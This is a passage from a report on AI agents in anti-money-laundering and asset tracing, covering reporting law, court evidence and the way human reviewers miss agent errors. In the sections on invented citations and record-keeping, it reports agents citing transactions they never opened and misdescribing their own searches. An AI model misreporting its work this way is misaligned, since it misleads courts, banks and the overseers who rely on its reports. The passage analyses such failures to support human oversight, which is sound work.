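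An AI agent can't fill this post. But the duty to assess suspicious activity falls on the bank, and the Regulation doesn't expressly require the officer to read every report. A bank could therefore argue that an agent may send reports under criteria the officer has approved. This argument is weak except in the simplest cases, because the officer would be answering for suspicions she had never considered.

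Article 18 also restricts what a bank can outsource. A bank can pay a service provider to investigate alerts, but it generally can't outsource reporting suspicions, deciding on a customer's risk profile or approving the criteria for detecting suspicious activity. A limited exception lets another regulated firm in the same group and country file reports. A bank that outsources work remains fully liable and must be able to show its supervisor that it understands the provider's approach, so it can't just say that the vendor's agent recommended a decision.

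The law is less clear about when buying an agent becomes outsourcing. If the bank runs the software itself, its own staff are arguably still doing the work. If a vendor runs the agent and delivers finished decisions, the restrictions are much more likely to apply. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, has until 10 July 2027 to issue guidelines on outsourcing.

The Regulation also requires banks to record each assessment of a possible suspicion, including the information considered and the result, even if they decide not to report. They must normally keep the record for five years after the customer relationship ends. So although no person has to approve a closed alert, someone should later be able to find out why the agent closed it. Under a separate rule, banks in partnerships that exchange information about risky customers may share AI-generated material only if the process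 had "adequate human oversight".

### The personal duty to report in the UK

British law places more responsibility on individuals. Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, someone who works in a regulated business, such as a bank, commits an offence if she fails to report a suspicion of money laundering that arose from her work. The offence applies only if she can help identify the launderer or the property, and defences include having a reasonable excuse. An employee normally meets the duty by telling the firm's nominated officer, who in most banks is the reporting officer.

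That officer has a separate duty under section 331 to report to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable if an employee's disclosure gives him knowledge, suspicion or reasonable grounds for suspicion. The maximum penalty for either offence is five years in prison. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 also require the officer to consider each internal disclosure in light of the relevant information available to the firm and decide whether the disclosure justifies suspicion. An agent can collect that information and recommend an answer, but the officer must decide.

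The threshold for suspicion is low. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal described it as a possibility that is "more than fanciful", though a vague feeling of unease isn't enough. Because reasonable grounds are sufficient, an officer can commit the offence without suspecting anything. For example, an agent might give him a summary recommending no report and a 40-page file with the decisive payment on page 31. If he reads only the summary, he has a poor defence, since a prosecutor could argue that he had received the information.

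If the agent closes the alert before any employee sees it, however, it may be impossible to find an individual who committed an offence under either section. Section 330 depends on information coming to a person, and section 331 on a disclosure to the officer. The firm could still face regulatory action for inadequate controls. Employees have an incentive not to review the alerts an agent has closed, because they take on a legal risk by looking at them.

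Regulators can also penalise a reporting officer without a criminal case. In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority fined Steven Smith, the former reporting officer of Sonali Bank (UK), £17,900 and barred him from similar roles. He had failed to identify serious weaknesses in the bank's controls and reassured its management that the controls were working. An officer who assures management that an AI agent works without testing it could face a similar penalty.

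### American rules on reporting

US law requires a bank to file suspicious activity reports but lets the bank choose who decides whether to file. Officers can still be personally liable. FinCEN pursued Thomas Haider, a former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, for failures that included not ensuring that the company reported agents it had reason to suspect of fraud. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and agreed to stay out of compliance work for three years.

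In a second case, closer to automated review, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank, $450,000 in 2020. The bank had capped the number of alerts its software produced, largely to match the number of staff available to review them, and he had failed to act adequately on warnings. He was fined for how the system operated rather than for a decision on a particular customer. An executive who lets an agent close alerts to keep the queue short should expect to be held responsible for the agent's settings.

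In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies reduced some of the work around SARs in answers to frequently asked questions. After filing a SAR, a bank can rely on its ordinary risk-based monitoring instead of carrying out a separate review to see whether the activity has continued. A bank also doesn't have to document a decision not to file, and if it chooses to, a short statement will usually be enough.

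According to another answer, cash deposits close to the $10,000 reporting threshold aren't enough by themselves to require a SAR. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the threshold. An agent instructed to report every series of deposits just under $10,000 would therefore go further than the law requires, and might report the garden centre owner only because his takings happen to fall in that range.

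The same agent will need different settings in the EU and the US. From July 2027, an agent in the EU must record why it found nothing suspicious, while US law doesn't require such a record. An American bank would be unwise to omit it, because writing it adds almost no work and the bank can't check the agent's closed alerts without it.

### The proposed American reform

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger change, still pending, to the rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises the proposal. A bank would need a compliance officer in the United States who is responsible for day-to-day compliance and accessible to regulators, but the summary contains no requirement that the officer approve each SAR or closed alert.

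Under a proposed rule, FinCEN's director would consider whether a bank uses innovative tools such as AI when deciding whether to take enforcement action. The tools would have to demonstrate that the bank's programme is effective. The proposed wording, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, refers to "demonstrable outputs", so a bank wouldn't get credit for buying an agent unless it could show results. The use of AI is one of several considerations, along with how useful the bank's information is to law enforcement.

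FinCEN would generally take action against a bank with a properly designed programme only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) contrasts such failures with "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, which would no longer be the focus. This distinction suits human analysts, whose mistakes vary. An agent that misunderstands one type of payment may make the same mistake on every alert of that type, so an error that looks isolated in a single file could be systemic.

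Auditors would also have to test programmes against objective criteria instead of substituting their own judgment for the bank's. They could reasonably measure how often an agent's decisions fail the bank's own standards. They would find it harder to object that they would have decided a particular alert differently, although most of the wrong decisions in Bretton's test were errors of judgment.

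The reform isn't yet law. On 30 November, WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) still described it as a proposal. FinCEN proposes that the rule take effect 12 months after it becomes final, so even if FinCEN had adopted it on 1 December, banks would have had until the end of 2027 to comply.

### Guidance that leaves out agents

American bank regulators have long published guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a quantitative model that is wrong or that it misuses. A 2021 statement explained how its principles applied to anti-money-laundering systems. In April 2026 the regulators withdrew that statement and their main guidance from 2011, and replaced them with the document announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued the document jointly with the Federal Reserve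 and the FDIC.

The new guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring and the use of vendors' models. It expressly excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, so a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it.

At a large bank, the guidance would cover the scoring models in systems such as Co-Investigator AI, but not the agents, whose errors are harder for a reviewer to detect.

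Despite the exclusion, banks still need controls on the agents they use, because they have to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme and file the SARs that the law requires. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected "other risk-management and governance practices" to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. She had no replacement guidance to point to. In April the agencies had said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, which is normally an early step towards new guidance.

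FinCEN also shares the industry's concerns about the older approach of applying model-risk principles to anti-money-laundering programmes, including the burden this creates. The burden concern has some merit, since a bank that has to revalidate a model after every small change may keep an outdated one for longer. But the KYBench results are a reason to retest an agent even after a minor change to its instructions.

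### Hong Kong's emphasis on the board

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, is pressing them to use more AI. Its head of enforcement, Raymond Chan, warns in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) that "standing still is not an option". The HKMA has asked banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to study the use of AI in their monitoring and draw up plans. It will track their progress over the next 24 months.

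The HKMA holds a bank's board and senior management responsible when AI influences a risk assessment or decision. They must be able to explain how the models work, how the bank validates the results, and how it manages bias, over-reliance and drift (a decline in performance as customers or criminals change their behaviour). The HKMA expects banks to set up governance committees with both business and control staff, and their boards to approve how much AI risk the bank will accept. It also expects real-time monitoring of the models and annual tests against set scenarios.

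The HKMA wants AI to speed up investigations "without compromising judgement", but its general expectations apply to the system as a whole and, unlike the EU's Article 76(5), don't reserve particular decisions for a person. A board could meet them with an agent that closes low-risk alerts by itself, provided the board had evidence of how often the agent was wrong.

Board responsibility also covers alerts that no employee has seen, which the British criminal offences may not. Its weakness is that directors see error rates and summaries rather than individual alerts. Those reports will include missed escalations only if the bank re-examines closed alerts.

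## Turning an AI trace into evidence for a court

When a bank's AI agent gets an alert wrong, the bank answers to its regulator. An asset trace may get tougher scrutiny, because the account holder can hire an expert to attack it in court. An agent can't take an oath or face cross-examination, so a person has to check its findings and swear to them.

The amount this person has to prove grows as the case goes on. Suppose a company loses £2 million to fraud, and its agent traces £600,000 of the money to an account at a cryptocurrency exchange. In an English civil case, the stages would look like this:

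| Stage | What the judge must find | What a witness must be able to swear to |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Nothing, because no judge is involved yet | Nothing |
| Order for the exchange's records | A good arguable case that there was a fraud and that the exchange was caught up in it | Why the money seems to have reached this exchange |
| Freezing order | A good arguable claim and a real risk that the holder will move the assets | The trace so far, the source of each fact and every known weakness |
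| Judgment after a trial | The claim is more likely right than wrong | Every link from the theft to the account, and the method behind it |

Criminal cases also start with a low standard of proof. In May 2022 a Washington magistrate judge found probable cause to charge someone with sending over $10 million in bitcoin between the United States and a sanctioned country, according to Sidley's *Blockchain Tracing*. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a trace that supports a charge may be too weak to prove guilt at trial.

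### Freezing an account without warning its owner

The company will normally apply for a freezing order without telling the account holder, since a warning would let him move the money. The judge hears one side, often within days of the theft. The company must show a good arguable case, which can have less than an even chance of winning at trial, so an incomplete trace may be enough. It also needs solid evidence that the holder is likely to hide or spend the assets. If the agent has picked the wrong account, this evidence is probably wrong too, because the suspicious transfers were someone else's.

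An ordinary freezing order covers the account holder's assets up to the value of the claim. If the company argues that the coins in the account belong to it, it can instead ask for a proprietary injunction over them. The company then doesn't have to show a risk that the holder will move the coins, but its claim to them depends entirely on the trace.

Evidence for a freezing order goes into an affidavit. The witness has to separate what she knows herself from what she believes based on information from others, and give the source of that information. The agent's report is a poor source, so she should open the ledger entry or register extract behind each statement and cite that instead.

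Because the account holder isn't there to defend himself, the company has a duty of full and frank disclosure. It must tell the judge every fact that matters to the decision, including facts that hurt its case. In *Brink's Mat v Elcombe* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that the duty also covers facts the applicant would have known if it had made proper inquiries. The applicant must draw the judge's attention to a damaging fact, not just include it on page 300 of an exhibit.

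An agent can make a company breach this duty without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose the stolen money passed through an account that made two payments of £600,000 on the same day. The agent followed only one of them, and its report doesn't mention the other. The company's lawyer tells the judge that the trace leads to this account holder. A month later, the account holder's expert finds the second payment. The lawyer didn't know about it, but the agent's log listed both payments, and reading the log would have been a proper inquiry.

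The judge can then cancel the order, even if the company might have obtained it by disclosing both payments. Cancelling it is meant to deprive the company of any advantage it gained from the breach and to deter others. The judge can instead keep the order or grant a new one, and will consider how important the omission was and whether it was innocent. But the money may be gone if the first order lapses for even a few hours.

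The inquiry a court expects before it grants an order depends on the time available and on how much damage the order could do. A mistake about one transfer shouldn't lose the applicant the order if it makes no difference to the result. A company that has had one night to prepare can tell the judge that an AI agent produced the trace, that a named investigator checked the eight transfers leading to this account, and that nobody has examined the other branches. Disclosing this weakens the application a little but makes the order much harder to challenge later.

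The company must also normally undertake to pay damages if the court later decides that the order caused the account holder a loss and that the company should compensate him. The judge can extend the undertaking to third parties and require the company to put up security. If the account holder is an innocent trader who lost a £50,000 contract because he couldn't pay his supplier, the company may have to pay him that sum as well as its own legal costs. The company may have a claim against the agent's vendor, depending on their contract, but the trader doesn't have to wait for that claim to be resolved.

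In England, public authorities generally don't have to give this undertaking when they are enforcing the law, and in the United States the federal government is exempt from the usual requirement to provide security for an injunction. An innocent owner may therefore bear the cost of a mistake by an AI agent used by the police. This is a reason for police to review a trace more thoroughly before a freeze, although they have less money at stake than a private claimant.

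### Sterlingov and software that can be checked by hand

No reported judgment has yet tested an AI agent's trace in detail. The closest American precedent concerns Reactor, a program made by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. US prosecutors used it against Roman Sterlingov, whom they accused of running a mixer called Bitcoin Fog. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) reports that the mixer allegedly laundered $400 million.

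Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. The Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision gives judges several factors to weigh, including whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, and how often it is wrong. Sterlingov's lawyers argued that Reactor was "junk science" with no peer review and no known error rate. Fortune (2024) reported that their expert Jonelle Still, who worked for a rival of Chainalysis, called its attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees such companies. The defence later lost her testimony.

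Judge Randolph Moss explained why he admitted the evidence in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024). He accepted that other experts hadn't reviewed all of Reactor's methods and that Chainalysis didn't centrally collect an error rate. But Reactor's main method was co-spending, the widely accepted practice of grouping the addresses that fund a single transaction. Anyone with the public ledger and many hours could check a particular group of addresses by hand. He also found substantial evidence that the software was highly reliable and, if anything, conservative in grouping addresses. The defence could still challenge the evidence in front of the jury.

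He found only that the testimony more likely than not met Rule 702. The jury still had to decide whether to believe the testimony, and it convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking him to Bitcoin Fog sufficiently reliable, according to *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* (Keely, 2026). That evidence also included an FBI comparison of internet addresses, which the appeal judges had questioned at the hearing in May, so the ruling does not necessarily endorse Reactor itself.

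Moss's point about checking by hand also supports using an agent's trace as evidence. The transfers an agent lists are on the same public ledger, so an expert can confirm each one without knowing how the agent found it. Moss's other reasons are harder to apply to agents. Co-spending is a fixed rule that gives the same answer every time, whereas GPT-6 Astra produced different lists from the same clues in the SpankChain case. Agents are not always conservative either. In the ATO case, AMLAgent submitted 333 of the 334 records.

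An agent may also be easier to attack on its error rate, because researchers have published error rates for some agents. A defence lawyer could cite AMLAgent's mean precision of about 81% and ask why the jury should trust a similar tool. The witness would need to answer that she had checked these particular transfers herself. That answer is convincing if the prosecution relies on a single path of ten transfers, but not if it claims that the money went nowhere else.

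The case also involved a dispute over disclosure. According to a court ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the defence received a more detailed account of Reactor's methods at the court's urging. That account hadn't existed when the government's experts wrote their reports. The defence also wanted a software expert to examine the source code, and Chainalysis (2023) responded by proposing a protective order for it. Source code would be much less useful for an AI agent, because most of the agent's behaviour comes from a language model with billions of numerical settings. An expert can't read these settings like a list of rules, and the tracing firm may not have access to them. The log of what the agent did in the investigation is more useful to disclose.

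### D'Aloia and the method that didn't hold up

Fabrizio D'Aloia's claim passed the early stages in the English courts but failed at trial. Fraudsters had tricked him into sending them about £2.5 million in cryptocurrency, much of it in USDT, a token tied to the dollar. In 2022 a High Court judge, hearing only his side, found a good arguable case against several exchanges and granted him interim orders. By the 2024 trial, the only exchange still in dispute was Bitkub, a Thai company that nobody accused of taking part in the fraud. D'Aloia argued that some of his USDT had reached a Bitkub account and that the exchange had held it on trust for him.

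The High Court's judgment in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown Category A* (2024) was good news for fraud victims in general. Richard Farnhill, sitting as a deputy judge, held that USDT is property. Clifford Chance (2024) considers the ruling important for its guidance on how the tracing rules apply to USDT and on when an exchange may have to repay a victim. Holmes and Valkov, in *High Court confirms viability of tracing and other claims against crypto exchanges*, note that the court was open to such claims in principle.

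But D'Aloia had to prove that his own USDT had reached the Bitkub account, and he couldn't. The money had mixed with other people's on the way, and his expert hadn't consistently applied the first-in, first-out rule he said he had used. Both ends of the trail were on the blockchain, but that wasn't enough without a sound method of connecting the theft to the account. Wyatt and Whitehouse (2024), in *D'Aloia*, also blame flaws in the trial evidence and in how the lawyers had pleaded the claim, so a better trace alone might not have saved it.

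Without a set rule for tracing stolen money through mixed accounts, an AI agent such as AMLAgent could follow the oldest money out of one account and the newest out of the next. Each step would look reasonable by itself, and the inconsistency might not come out until cross-examination. The reviewer should choose the rule with a lawyer, recalculate the amounts at every mixed account and check whether any of the stolen money still reaches the end of the trace.

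English rules on expert evidence make it difficult to leave this work to the agent. An expert's report must identify who carried out any test or examination the expert relied on, give that person's qualifications and say whether the expert supervised it. An agent has no qualifications, so the expert has to explain how she supervised it and why she accepts the result. The report must also set out the range of opinion where experts could disagree.

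Flawed tracing can also harm third parties. CMS's *Jones v Persons Unknown* (2025) warns of this risk when discussing a later High Court judgment involving a claimant who had relied on flawed expert evidence. The risk is greatest with interim orders and undefended judgments, because there may be no opposing expert to find the mistake.

### AI evidence without an expert

Both cases involved experts who testified. A party might instead try to present an agent's trace through a paralegal who typed in the question and printed the answer. She could truthfully swear that this was the output, but she couldn't say whether it was reliable. American judges have been working on a rule to close this gap, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707.

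Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that courts normally deal with second-hand statements through the hearsay rule, because the other side can't cross-examine the original speaker. Nobody can cross-examine an AI system, so the committee compared its output to expert opinion instead. Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion, but it is unclear whether it applies if nobody testifies as an expert.

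The version of the proposed rule published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. It drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commentators found "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant.

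In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule instead of advancing it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commentators wanted to require an expert every time, but others argued that unbiased validation tests could show that a system was reliable.

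The dispute over validation tests matters for tracing agents because a party might offer a test such as AMLBench or ABF-Bench instead of an expert. Neither test came from independent researchers, and results varied so much between thefts that a good average score would be weak evidence that a particular trace is correct. The committee's preference for an expert is sensible as long as these problems remain.

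Draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not law, and the committee that supervises the rules sent it back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee planned a conference on it for autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Until then, a party offering a trace can avoid the risk of an argument over which rule applies by calling an expert.

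### Invented citations

Courts have less patience with AI errors that a lawyer could have caught by checking the source. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant's filings cited 45 authorities, 18 of which didn't exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that lawyers who cite fake material could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

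American judges have imposed harsher penalties than small fines. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a prison case over invented citations, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. She found that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring others.

A third case is closer to asset tracing because it involved an expert. In *Kohls v Ellison*, a lawsuit over Minnesota's deepfake law, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation used GPT-4o to help draft his declaration. It cited two articles that didn't exist. In January 2025 the judge excluded the whole declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. Although the false citations supported only a few of his points, the judge no longer trusted the rest.

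An expert who submits an agent's trace risks citing a false transaction number, just as a lawyer who relies on AI risks citing a false case name. The transaction number is harder for a tired reader to notice. The agent is more likely to cite a real transaction that it never opened, as Claude Code did in ABF-Bench. On a short path, the expert can look up every cited transaction in a few minutes. For a list of 2,000 transfers, software can check that each one exists and that its date, amount and addresses match, leaving the expert to judge whether the transfers belong together.

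### Asking another country for help

If the exchange or the account holder is abroad, police can send a request for mutual legal assistance. Treaties set out what it must contain. Under the UN Convention against Corruption, a request includes:

- the authority making the request and the investigation it concerns
- a summary of the relevant facts
- the help sought, the purpose and any special procedure to follow
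- the identity, location and nationality of the people concerned, where possible

A request to confiscate property must describe the property, including its location and, where relevant, its estimated value, and give enough facts for the other country to seek an order under its own law. If the requesting country already has a confiscation order, it must send a legally admissible copy of it and describe the steps it took to notify innocent third parties.

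The foreign authority needs an account or property that it can find and facts that connect it to the crime, and it will have to convince its own judge. The statement "The agent traced the funds to your jurisdiction" meets none of these needs. In the United States, for example, a court can restrain property for a foreign forfeiture case based on an affidavit that gives a reasonable basis to believe the property will be part of the eventual judgment. A named investigator has to write that affidavit or supply its contents, and may have to answer questions about it months later.

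The foreign judge may know nothing about the software, and the account holder's lawyer can challenge the request in that court. A method that a local expert can repeat is therefore more useful than a long explanation of the agent. With the transaction numbers and the rule for mixed money, the expert can follow the path without the agent, so the agent doesn't have to produce the same answer twice. The expert also needs to know who assigned each label linking an address to a real owner, and on what evidence.

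A foreign court may require a certified copy of a company register or a bank statement, and an agent's summary can't be certified as one. Intelligence that one financial intelligence unit shares with another normally can't be used in court without the sender's consent. If an agent has combined that intelligence with public records in a single narrative, someone has to separate the two before the request goes out.

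FATF's *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices* (November 2025) encourages authorities to contact each other informally before sending a formal request, so that they can identify the assets and learn what the other country requires. An agent's early leads suit this stage because nobody has to swear to them yet. The investigator can ask whether an account exists before spending weeks proving the whole trail to it, provided the suspect doesn't learn of the question.

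Private claimants can't use mutual legal assistance. They have to start proceedings in the other country or ask their own court to send a letter of request for evidence. The foreign court will again want particular documents and a witness who can explain why the documents matter.

### The record to keep

The witness may face these questions two years after the trace, when the vendor has retired the model and the company register has changed. She can't recreate the search then, so she has to save the record while the agent works.

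| What to keep | Details | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries run | Exact wording, time, source and who authorised access | Did the agent look in the right places, and lawfully? |
| Records returned | Original files or certified copies, with transaction numbers and the date of each extract | Does the evidence support this statement? |
| Branches not followed | Each recipient or page the agent skipped, the amount involved and the reason | Could the money have gone somewhere else? |
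| Tool and model version | Model name, settings, instructions, label database and rule for mixed money | What method produced this result? |
| Corrections made | The agent's original answer, the change, who made it and why | Did a person check this, and did she remove anything inconvenient? |

The software should write most of this record automatically, from the calls made to databases. An agent's description of its search isn't a substitute, since the agent may list a database entry that it never opened. Investigators can also compute a digital fingerprint of each file when they save it. If the file changes later, the fingerprint will no longer match.

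The branches the agent skipped are the hardest part to record. In a theft the size of Bybit, there are too many to list each one with a reason. The reviewer can instead record the total that left the path at each account and examine the largest payments. In the example of the two £600,000 payments, a single line showing another £600,000 unaccounted for would have prompted the lawyer to look before she went to the judge.

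A complete record can also help the other side. Prosecutors in England and the United States have to disclose material that undermines their case, which could include a branch of the trace that points to another suspect or a correction that ruled a suspect out. In civil cases, legal privilege may protect some of an investigator's working notes. Before the agent starts, a lawyer should settle what is protected and how to keep any SAR out of the file. Deleting the log to avoid the problem would be much worse, because the witness would have to defend a conclusion without being able to explain where it came from.

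## Why reviewers miss errors, and how to measure it

A complete record of an agent's work helps only if the reviewer notices the agent's errors, and there is little evidence on how often bank reviewers do. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a literature review, found that earlier research mostly studied the software's accuracy or the bank's compliance and neglected how analysts make decisions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" component of responsible AI in online investigations.

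Experiments in other fields help explain why people miss errors. A bank has to test its own reviewers to find out how many errors they miss.

### One wrong closure in 115

In this illustrative example, a bank's agent handles 10,000 alerts, of which 500 deserve escalation. It escalates 85% of those 500 and correctly closes 90% of the other 9,500.

| | Agent escalates | Agent closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
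| Deserves escalation | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Harmless | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,375 | 8,625 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,625 closed alerts, 75 (one in 115) were closed wrongly. The bank could truthfully report either that over 99% of the agent's closures are correct or that the agent wrongly closes 15% of the alerts that should stay open.

Checking every closure takes about 860 hours at six minutes each, and a reviewer will come across an error about once every eleven and a half hours. The bank might instead check a random 5%, which takes 43 hours. That sample contains about four of the 75 errors, and a reviewer who spots half of them finds two.

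Finding two errors in 431 closures gives an estimated error rate of just under 0.5%, about half the true rate. The reviewer also has a 15% chance of finding no errors in the sample, which the bank might take as proof that the agent is safe.

### Tests with financial-crime staff

*AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025), a master's thesis, reports the closest experiment to this kind of work. It tested 52 employees in the anti-money-laundering department of a Georgian bank. Each did two tasks with a chatbot and two without. The four tasks were to review a contract in Slovak, summarise a company from a Russian document, search for bad news about a company, and check the background of someone opening an account.

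With the chatbot, the employees took 13.8 minutes per task on average instead of 28.5, and their accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.9%. They also made fewer corrections and were more satisfied. But Bagashvili doesn't report planting any errors in the chatbot's answers or scoring the chatbot by itself, so it's unclear whether the employees improved on its answers or just copied them. The abstract also describes five tasks and two separate groups, which doesn't match the design described elsewhere in the thesis.

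Two older experiments involved fraud analysts who decided whether to accept card payments to an online retailer. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), the analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding a model's risk score made them faster and less accurate, and explaining the score restored only part of the lost accuracy. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) repeated the test under more realistic conditions and found no evidence that the explanations helped. Even under those conditions, one analyst said the experiment was much less stressful than real work because analysts had fewer transactions to review in the time allowed. Another checked the explanations carefully but expected to get faster after learning to trust them.

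Both experiments used scoring models, and an agent's written argument may be more persuasive than a number.

### Accepting the agent's answer

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, for example if she agrees to close the garden centre owner's alert because the agent recommended it. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, for example if she never looks at the eight of his fourteen counterparties that the draft doesn't mention.

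Most experiments measure only errors of commission, in which a reviewer follows wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to fall on the same side of a 25% threshold as the AI's. The change was wrong in 38 of those 67 cases and right in the other 29, so bad advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of all assessments. The chance of following a wrong suggestion is higher, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right.

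*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment couldn't measure omissions because everyone received a suggestion before they could act.

Reviewers seem less prone to automation bias when they are experts doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their jobs, while most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result or gave experts an unfamiliar task. This is encouraging for banks, whose reviewers are doing their own jobs, but someone who checks 80 similar closures a day may care less about each one than a doctor does about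 a diagnosis.

Reviewers also miss some types of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, including the errors. Participants corrected 82% of the errors that involved a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell. They corrected only 31% when the figure was in the right place but broke one of the rules for what counted, even though the rules were on the screen the whole time.

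A misapplied rule resembles the poor judgment behind most of the wrong decisions in Bretton's test. That kind of mistake is visible in the draft, but Beck and colleagues' result suggests that a reviewer may still miss it. Her attitude to AI may also matter, since participants who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions.

### Starting from a finished draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or account a person sees. It can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the agent. She may check every sentence of a draft about the garden centre's spring sales but never consider that the business might be a front, because the draft presents the case as a question about seasonal trade.

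*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people made decisions using a risk score. They anchored on the score, but it didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

A written argument can have a similar effect. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examined an agent that could depart from a fraud model's verdict and give its reasons. The agent's coherent reasoning was a source of misplaced confidence rather than a sign of better judgment. Reviewers should therefore check the agent's decision and its explanation separately, since the agent can give a good explanation for a bad decision.

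*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 people working with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty programs. Participants readily identified faults that made the automatic checks fail. When a faulty program passed the checks, they often missed the fault while remaining highly confident. Some made only generic checks of their own, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it.

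Closed alerts are more like the programs that passed, because a wrong closure looks the same as a correct one. A reviewer who opens the links in a draft to confirm the amounts is doing a generic check. It is more useful to work out what the records would show if the customer were laundering money, and then look for that. For the garden centre, the reviewer could compare cash deposits with purchases of stock, since a business that sells more plants in April has to buy more plants.

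Links to the records still help because they make the AI's answer easier to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Researchers have found this prevalence effect in radiology and airport baggage screening, and it doesn't depend on AI. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, even though they had practised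 and knew how common the cancerous images were.

Wrong closures in the illustrative bank are more than ten times rarer than that. Reading an alert differs from glancing at a cell, so the 51.1% doesn't carry over directly, but it is realistic to assume that a reviewer spots half the errors.

Pooling the students' answers made this worse. When Epping and colleagues took the majority answer of seven students, the miss rate at 10% prevalence went up. If each person has a probability p of recognising a cancerous cell, a majority of three independent people recognises it with probability

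p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is lower than p whenever p is below one half. A majority vote strengthens whichever answer is more common, which here was the wrong one.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical image-labelling app. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The app also mixed in images with known answers and told users whether they had labelled them correctly. When half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. For a bank, more false alarms would mean reopening more harmless alerts, which takes time but rarely lets a criminal go.

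Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. The group's answers were too low, so Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to estimate a correction:

ln(corrected odds) = α × ln(original odds) + β

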